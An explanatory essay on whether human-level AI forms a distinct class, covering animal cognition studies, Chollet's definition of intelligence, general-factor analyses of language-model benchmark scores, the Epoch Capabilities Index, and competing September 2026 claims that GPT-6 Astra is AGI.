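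The larger weakness is the step from computing to explaining. Turing proved his result, but nobody has a similar proof about explanation. A home computer from the 1980s would be a universal computer if it had enough memory, but it explained nothing. Deutsch accepts that computing power is not enough and thinks a universal explainer needs a particular kind of program. In 2012 he wrote that nobody yet knew how to write one.

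*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modeling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. If the brain is one of those systems, we couldn't build AGI by simulating a brain. But the developers of today's language models didn't start with a model of the brain, so the argument would also have to rule out other routes to the same abilities.

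Even if Deutsch is right, no finite test could show that a system is universal. Someone who knows only Roman numerals will pass every test that stops at 3,999. An examiner can ask for larger numbers, but each success only shows that the limit, if there is one, is higher. To establish that there is no limit, the examiner would have to look at the rule the person is using. With an AI system, that means studying how it works as well as what it can do.

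### Darwin's claim and "Darwin's mistake"

One way to check for a gap between human minds and others is to compare people with animals. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between people and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disputed this in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accept that human minds evolved from animal ones, but argue that only people can reason systematically about abstract relations between things, regardless of what those things look like.

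Penn and colleagues draw part of their evidence from experiments on "same" and "different". Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell a display of sixteen identical icons from a display of sixteen different ones, and can then do the same with icons they have never seen. But their accuracy falls sharply when the displays contain only a few icons. To someone who has the abstract concept, two different icons are just as clearly "different" as sixteen. Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals are responding to how varied the display looks. They interpret much of the evidence about tool use and social life the same way, arguing that animals respond to visible patterns and don't reason about hidden causes such as gravity or beliefs.

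The journal published replies alongside the article. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton defended the abilities of birds in the crow family. In their earlier work, scrub-jays that had stolen other birds' food moved their own food to a new place if another bird had watched them hide it, while jays that had never stolen did not. The birds seemed to use their experience of stealing to predict what a watcher might do. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued that words for relations help both children and apes to reason about them, so language may account for more of the gap than Penn and colleagues allow.

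Later evidence narrowed the gap. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows that had learned to match cards that looked alike could also match them by relation, without further training. When shown a card with two identical shapes, the crows chose another card with two identical shapes over a card with two different ones, even though neither card shared a shape with the first.

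Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, side mostly with Darwin and conclude that human intelligence doesn't differ in quality from that of many animals, except in complex language. Chimpanzees sometimes finish shaping a tool before using it, which suggests that they have its form in mind, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects. The exception for language is large, however, because Pothos and Widdows find no evidence that animals do science, and they credit written language with making possible the worldwide communities of knowledge on which science depends.

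Penn and colleagues describe a discontinuity "in the degree" to which people and animals can handle abstract relations. This is a large jump along a scale, and it doesn't rule out anything in between. The species that might have filled the gap, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Even if there is a gap among living animals, AI developers could build systems that fall inside it.

### Having skills and acquiring them

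François Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them suggests another possible basis for a class. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises him as arguing that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. He therefore defines a system's intelligence, very roughly, as the difficulty of the new situations it learns to handle, divided by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent, even though they are now equally skilled at the game.

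This replaces one scale with another. Chollet names bands on the new scale. "Local" generalisation lets a program recognise new photographs of cats after seeing many others. "Broad" generalisation would let a domestic robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and "extreme" generalisation means coping with situations that share only abstract features with anything seen before. The boundaries between these bands are vague. The only obvious sharp point is zero, which separates systems that learn from those that don't, but a boundary there would put spam filters that learn in the same class as humans.

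In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks (2026) reject efficient learning as a requirement for human-level intelligence. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who needed one year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the difference between a child and a language model is too large for this comparison. She argues that children learn to speak from so little speech that they must be recognising patterns, while a model depends on the sheer amount of data.

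The chess comparison works for judging how well a system does something it has already learned, but not for judging how it will cope with something new. A company that has just introduced a form and has only five completed examples needs a worker who can learn from those five. It can't use one who needs five thousand, however good the result would eventually be.

### Sharp effects from smooth progress

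Todd drew a line because AI that crossed it could take over research. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, made a similar argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

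Smooth progress in AI could have abrupt effects. Suppose a project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does its share almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project goes twice as fast when AI can do half of the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent doubles the speed, and at 100 percent human speed no longer limits the project. Employment can also change abruptly. A company still has to employ someone if the last 1 percent of a job needs a person, but it may not need anyone once AI can do that part too.

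AI research could have a second threshold, because better AI can help produce better AI. If each unit of progress leads to another 0.9 units, which lead to 0.81 more, and so on, the total comes to ten units. At 0.99, the total is a hundred. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit until something else runs out, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments.

Neither calculation requires a natural class of human-level minds. Good's argument doesn't need his definition, because a machine that was very good at designing AI but bad at everything else could still start the process. Different jobs also have different thresholds. If a thousand occupations each changed overnight, but on dates spread over twenty years, the economy would change gradually. AI research is probably an exception, because automating it could make all the others change sooner.

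Thresholds also affect how to interpret economic evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a 2025 report that only a minority of companies were getting meaningful returns from AI, which they find hard to reconcile with claims of general intelligence. But if most of the benefit comes when a person no longer has to finish the work, a very capable system could bring small returns until then.

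### Does current AI already belong?

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence is real and that language models already have it. They look for breadth, or abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within each area. They judge how much is enough from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they are defending a class without a sharp boundary.

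Johnson reports that they also say a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every field, working as a human brain does or surpassing people. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is the ability to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. The second is expert performance, such as PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They say the leading models had met the first two by early 2026.

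Philosophers disagreed sharply about the article by Chen and colleagues. On Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the claim had been true for more than two years. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) calls the definition circular. It starts from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can, but he argues that this explains nothing if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". Feser also thinks the definition is too broad to exclude imitations, as "yellow metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but accuse critics who ask for physical abilities of anthropocentric bias. In *Turing cycles* (2026), P. D. Magnus calls human-level intelligence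 a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the article's question yes in one sense and no in another.

Starting from clear cases is a reasonable way to study something that nobody can yet define. People picked out gold long before anyone knew about protons, and they were right that most of their samples belonged together. Chemistry later showed what those samples had in common and why pyrite was different. Chen and colleagues have clear cases, but they don't offer a comparable explanation of what those cases share and why other cases differ.

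The same gap underlies a dispute about agency. Will Conner suggests on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it always answered questions accurately, would be intelligent without any goals of its own. On Boyd's account, researchers would have to find out whether forming goals depends on the same mechanism as planning and transfer, which an imagined case can't show.

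Other critics say behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, imagines a giant table that lists a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, yet it would not be intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table for every possible 100-word message would need 10^400 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter because his point is about the concept of intelligence. He is right that the example defeats any definition of intelligence based only on outputs, but it is a weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence. Since nobody could build the table, a system that answers enough new questions well must be doing something else, and researchers can try to find out what.

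In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that a known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, is enough to explain what language models do without any appeal to intelligence. People are different, in his view, because we don't fully understand how their minds work. This makes intelligence depend on our ignorance, so people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, any more than knowing that evolution favours reproduction explains how an eye works.

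Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer more direct evidence about mechanisms, from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers. This suggests that the models reached their verdicts differently, although the experiment covers one task and used models from 2025 or earlier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount AI solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly a rapid search through known techniques. That part of their case has weakened, because AI has since proved much harder and more famous conjectures.

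If AI systems and people do similar things for different reasons, they may belong to separate classes. Sharks and dolphins are both fast, streamlined swimmers, but sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals. Someone who had studied only dolphins could correctly predict much about how a shark swims, but would also expect it to come up for air. A tester who assumes that an AI that matches doctors on exams also has their other abilities could make a similar mistake.

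## What do test scores show about one ability or many?

Researchers can compare scores to check whether success on one task predicts success on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, and he proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers now run similar analyses of AI models' scores on sets of tests.

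### From a table of scores to one number

Suppose five people take three tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Dev | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Ella | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between two tests ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.94, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.60, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.58.

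To summarise the table with one number per person, a statistician first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The total variance of the three tests is then 3. The statistician then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. In the example its variance is 2.43, which is 81 percent of the total. Dev and Ella score high on it, and Ana and Ben score low.

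If k tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the best weights are equal and the share has a simple formula:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The sum of k rescaled scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each pair of tests contributes 2r. The condition on the weights divides this by k, so the component's variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing that by the k units of variation gives the component's share. With five tests that all correlate at 0.875, the component has a variance of 4.5 and a share of 90 percent.

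The share never falls to zero. Even five unrelated tests would give 20 percent, and four would give 25 percent. Adding tests lowers the share even when the correlations stay the same. At r = 0.5, five tests give 60 percent and twelve give 54 percent. Comparing percentages from batteries of different lengths is therefore risky.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, models only what the tests share and leaves out what is specific to each test, including measurement error, so it usually gives a somewhat lower figure. Researchers use both methods to estimate the general factor.

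People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that general factors from separately designed test batteries correlate with one another at more than 0.95, so the factor doesn't depend on one particular set of questions.

### The same pattern without a single cause

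Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern doesn't require a general ability. He generated artificial test scores by throwing dice, so no general ability had produced them. The scores still showed the pattern.

Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one measures, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. By the formula above, ten such tests give a first component that accounts for 55 percent of the variation, well within the human range. Yet the chance that at least one of the 100 abilities contributes to all ten tests is only about one in ten.

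A general factor is a pattern in test scores, and that pattern could arise without a single underlying cause. Some psychologists think that abilities start out separate and then strengthen one another. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that testers can measure a model's generality without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence produces the results. They define generality by how well the model performs across a range of tasks. They also want testers to report success at each level of difficulty, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on easy ones.

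That is enough to describe what a model has done, but not to predict how it will do on a new kind of task. In Thomson's example, past scores would not help predict results on a test that used a new set of small abilities.

### AI models have a strong general factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) is the best-known early study. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and cut the sample to 591 because many were slight variants of one another. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, well above the usual human figure.

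Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so one test could have 10,042 questions, and long tests have less random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrower than a good human one, with no tests of spatial ability. Beneath the general factor, only one smaller factor stood out, which combined knowledge and reading. Ilić and Gignac had expected four distinct groups of abilities (reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics), but that structure didn't fit the data.

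Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the scores better than one. Some other early studies favoured a single factor.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tracked the general factor over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 standard public benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but 58 percent of the scores were missing because developers hadn't run every model on every test. For the 19 models with scores on all of five core tests, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. He then split the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

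| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The share fell from 92 to 64 percent, but the last figure comes from only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that four models and four tests provide too little data to check whether a second factor is real. The drop between the two middle periods has slightly better support, because it also appears when he adds a fifth test, of graduate-level science. The share then goes from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. He attributes this drop to specialisation. He argues that laboratories were all training larger models in much the same way in 2023, and that some later built models for long chains of reasoning while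 others built them for programming or tool use.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five-test scores. The remaining scores for competition mathematics and graduate science rose and fell together, as did those for school arithmetic and programming. Most other pairs moved in opposite directions, and he concludes that improving one skill weakens another.

The negative average correlation is no evidence of a trade-off, though the two clusters may be real. The five tests had almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it amounts to subtracting the model's own average from each score. The leftovers must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. This alone gives the five leftovers an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

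Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used far more data, with answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including a single ability, six unrelated abilities, and a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. They tested each structure by using it to predict whether held-back answers were right. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the single-ability structure predicted a higher chance of success for the right one about 90 percent of the time. The figure for the general-plus-specific structure was 95 percent. Six unrelated abilities predicted equally well but fit the correlations between tests worst.

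The general factor was strong, but it didn't explain all the differences in scores. It rose reliably with a model's size, while the ability specific to following instructions depended on how developers had tuned the model and hardly at all on size. Some of the tuning that improved instruction-following was associated with lower scores on a loosely structured reasoning test, after accounting for the general factor. A general factor can also separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which is best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, about 90 percent of those in the top tenth of the public leaderboard stayed in the top tenth, but only one of those in the top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent.

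### Why the factor may look stronger than it is

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release dates can have the same effect on AI models. Early models were bad at nearly everything and later ones are good at most things, so any two tests will tend to correlate across a sample that spans several years, even if the skills they measure are otherwise unrelated.

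To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each test by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line, so a model counted as strong if it scored well for its release date. The first component's share on the five tests fell from 90 to 77 percent. All the correlations were still positive, so the general factor isn't just a product of release dates.

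Models from the same month still differ in size and cost, however. A large model usually beats a small one on most tests, and Hardy and colleagues found a link between the general factor and size, which suggests that size explains much of what remains. Size is a common cause, but it need not act through a single ability, since a bigger model could have more of Thomson's small abilities.

Shared training data could also produce the pattern. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text from the internet. If a developer adds textbooks to a model's training data, the model may improve at law, medicine and physics at the same time, without any gain in a general skill such as reasoning.

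AI laboratories also know which tests the public will use to judge them. A company that prepares its model for the ten best-known benchmarks will raise all ten scores at once. People can cram for exams too, but they aren't designed to do well on a particular list of them.

Finally, many entries on public leaderboards are altered or merged copies of a few original models, so 4,000 entries contain much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from larger samples that included more near-copies. This is reassuring about their filtering, but even their filtered sample of 591 contained related models.

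### One scale for many tests

The most widely used single score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. In mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It is meant to compare models that may never have taken the same test, since developers stop running old benchmarks once leading models get nearly everything right.

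The index borrows its formula from item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

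Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test with a slope of 0.1, and a newer model scores 73 percent. The newer model is then 10 points more capable. If it scores 27 percent on a hard test with the same slope, that test's difficulty is 10 points above its capability. A third model that scores 50 percent on the hard test must be 20 points more capable than the first, although the two have no test in common. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly, after adjusting the scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

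The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for other models had been 6 points a year.

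GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, as reported by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within a week, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

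GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 to 169 without the model changing. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever new results arrive, which can change every model's score. In November, it also switched to a new statistical method to estimate uncertainty better, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Score differences between models are therefore more meaningful within one edition of the index than across editions.

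The index's formula assumes a single capability from the start, so the index isn't evidence that one ability underlies the scores. If model A has a higher capability than model B, the formula predicts that A will do better on every benchmark. Real models don't always fit this prediction. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1, but Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and only 164 in software, where Fable scored 167.

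People would fit a single scale even less well, because it can't place someone ahead of an AI at simple puzzles and behind it at advanced mathematics.

Equal gains on the index don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an online forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The intervals come from the statistical model. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate. A gain of 10 points therefore meant tasks about four times as long, so steady progress on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

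### One dimension is not a gap

Minds could be spread along one dimension without a gap, as people's heights are, so even a perfect general factor would not show that human-level intelligence is a separate class. Ilić and Gignac point out that psychologists find the general factor in people at every level of ability, and argue that AGI in this sense should not mean reaching a particular level.

A strong general factor doesn't rule out a gap between groups of test-takers. Suppose two groups of equal size take five tests, and one group averages 30 on each test while the other averages 70. Within each group, scores on different tests are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 10. When the groups are combined, any two tests correlate at 0.8, and the first principal component accounts for 84 percent of the variance. All of that correlation comes from the difference between the groups.

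The American psychologist Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to tell these situations apart. He wanted to know whether some people belong to a distinct class with an inherited liability to schizophrenia or whether everyone has the liability to some degree. One of his methods sorts people by their scores on one test, divides them into groups with similar scores, and measures how much scores on two other tests vary together within each group.

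In the example with two groups, the lowest slice contains only the weaker group and the highest slice contains only the stronger group, so scores on the other two tests are unrelated within each of these slices. In a slice that mixes the groups equally, the scores vary together strongly, because members of the stronger group tend to score 40 points higher on both tests. The covariance, a measure of how much two scores vary together, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 × 40 = 400. In a slice with one strong member for every nine weak ones, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 × 40 = 144. A graph of the covariance in each slice has a peak in the middle. If the test-takers lie on a smooth spectrum, the graph is usually much flatter.

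Skewed scores can also create a peak, so Meehl wanted several independent methods to agree before anyone concluded that a class exists. Later researchers added another check, comparing the graph of the real data with graphs from simulated classes and simulated spectrums. In *Categories versus Dimensions in Personality and Psychopathology* (2012), Haslam, Holland and Kuppens reviewed 177 taxometric articles. About 39 percent of the findings favoured a class, but the better studies found classes much less often. After correcting for weaknesses in the methods, the reviewers estimated the true figure at 14 percent.

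Most of that work is about mental disorders and personality. For human intelligence, some of the most useful evidence comes from families. If very high scores had a special cause, it should affect how closely brothers and twins resemble one another. Shakeshaft and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking Positively*, looked for this effect in the records of three million Swedish conscripts, including 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. They found that the same genetic and environmental influences explained both high intelligence and intelligence in the normal range.

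The spectrum of ability has a break at the low end, between mild and severe intellectual disability. Reichenberg and colleagues reported in 2016 that the siblings of people with mild disability tended to score below average, as expected if mild disability is the low end of the ordinary range. The siblings of people with severe disability had roughly average scores. This suggests that severe disability often has a separate cause, such as a new mutation or an injury, that the rest of the family doesn't share.

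Before researchers could use Meehl's methods to look for a gap between people and other animals or machines, they would need one test battery that measures the same abilities in all of them.

None of the studies of AI models described here used taxometric methods. Meehl recommended samples of at least 300, and Ilić and Gignac had 591 models, so sample size alone would not prevent their use. But groups of near-copies could look like classes even though they only reflect which original models developers chose to modify.

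Tests can also create false classes. On the US history test that Ilić and Gignac used, the scores had a kurtosis of −1.64. Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution, and it can't go below about −1.5 if the distribution has a single peak, so the scores must have formed at least two clumps. These could reflect a real gap in ability, but a smooth spread of ability can produce clumps too. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, Epoch AI's formula predicts a score of 4 percent for a model 15 points below the difficulty and 96 percent for one 15 points above it. Scores rise quickly between those two points, so few models score in the middle.

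Combining many tests of different difficulty reduces this problem. In the table of index values that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, neighbouring models between 87 and 162 points are at most about 2.3 points apart, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the individual scores. The table covers only released models, so a gap in a future edition might only mean that a company chose to skip a release. Developers could check this by testing the versions they save while training a single model.

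## What happens when a single cut-off is used anyway?

Released models' scores are spread along the scale with no obvious gap, yet people keep announcing that AI has, or hasn't, reached the human level. Their conclusion usually follows from the definition they chose. In September 2026, executives and researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same model within days of each other.

### One model, several verdicts

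OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

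Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that either Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't turned out that way.

Huang had already announced AGI once that year, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it into one worth a billion dollars. Huang replied that it already could, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. In the same interview, he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman's test is an odd cut-off for human-level AI, since almost no human has passed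 it. When Huang announced AGI again in September, he didn't define it.

The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). He did, because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That incentive is a good reason to put the criteria in writing before the results come in, though it doesn't make the claim false.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The candidates include Turing's conversation test, an "employment test" and a list of ten varied tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra's results also varied widely between benchmarks, so people can cite different scores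 to support or dispute a claim of AGI. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

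Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived also has to specify which system they mean. That same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not that Astra could have found it alone.

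The consultancy Forrester had published its own criteria in August 2025. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester judged that Astra met them and was "competent AGI", which it defines as software that acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" requires a "Competent" system to match the median skilled adult at most tasks. Forrester deserves credit for committing to criteria in advance, but it sells advice on preparing for AI, and its criteria don't require much generality.

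| Who | Condition for AGI | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | None stated | AGI has arrived |
| Greg Brockman | Each person's own threshold | Yes, in his own view |
| Forrester | Effective in one domain under close supervision, among other criteria | Yes, barely |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Matches all human cognitive abilities | Very unlikely |
| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | No definition is stable enough to apply | Not established |

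Walsh told Information Age he would be very surprised if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. By that standard, a single failure outweighs any number of successes. Critics can also switch standards. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but judged Astra by his own list of ten tasks, some of which seem to require superintelligence.

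### Same evidence, different definitions

People in the September dispute chose different evidence as well as different definitions. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones had isolated the effect of the definition by keeping the evidence fixed and testing one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance could certify it. Definitions based on replacing paid labour could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy.

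The words "well-educated adult" make the claim sound more demanding than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to match such a person on every broad ability, but the claim only requires it to win at "many" tasks, and whoever makes the claim can choose which ones. For example, a calculator with a built-in encyclopedia would meet this standard.

Aguilera Briones also graded one example from each family on five points:

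- whether it leads to a test whose result competent judges would agree on
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it is clear about autonomy
- whether it names a precise standard of comparison
- whether the rule stays the same over time

Task performance, the only family that could certify the claim, got the lowest grade on four of the five. The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Chollet each got the highest grade on three, and no definition got it on all five. These grades are one person's judgements, and independent raters have not yet checked them.

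The grades also measure only how well a definition would settle a public dispute. A supporter of the claim could reply that whether AI can solve unfamiliar puzzles hardly matters if it already does most of what educated adults are paid to do. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for a looser definition, but wants people to make it openly rather than assume that definition when they make claims about the evidence.

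### Ten abilities, one total

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid much of this vagueness by fixing the abilities in advance. Each of the ten is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
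| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in two years, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve. A forecaster who extended the trend in the total would expect GPT-5's successor to reach 87 two years later. The successor couldn't reach 87 by improving only the other seven abilities, because perfect scores on those would bring the total to 77.

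Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to emphasise breadth. Other weights would be just as easy to defend. If storing memories were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities split the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44. If mathematics and reading and writing were worth 20 points each and the other eight split the remaining 60 equally, it would score 68. With a cut-off of 50, GPT-5 would therefore fail under the first weighting and pass under the second.

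The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the score of 57 is for a model from August 2025. Before Astra's release, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with the right software around it would do better, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100 percent on every ability. He also suspected that even a perfect score wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

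Even supporters of the definition have used a cut-off below 100. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

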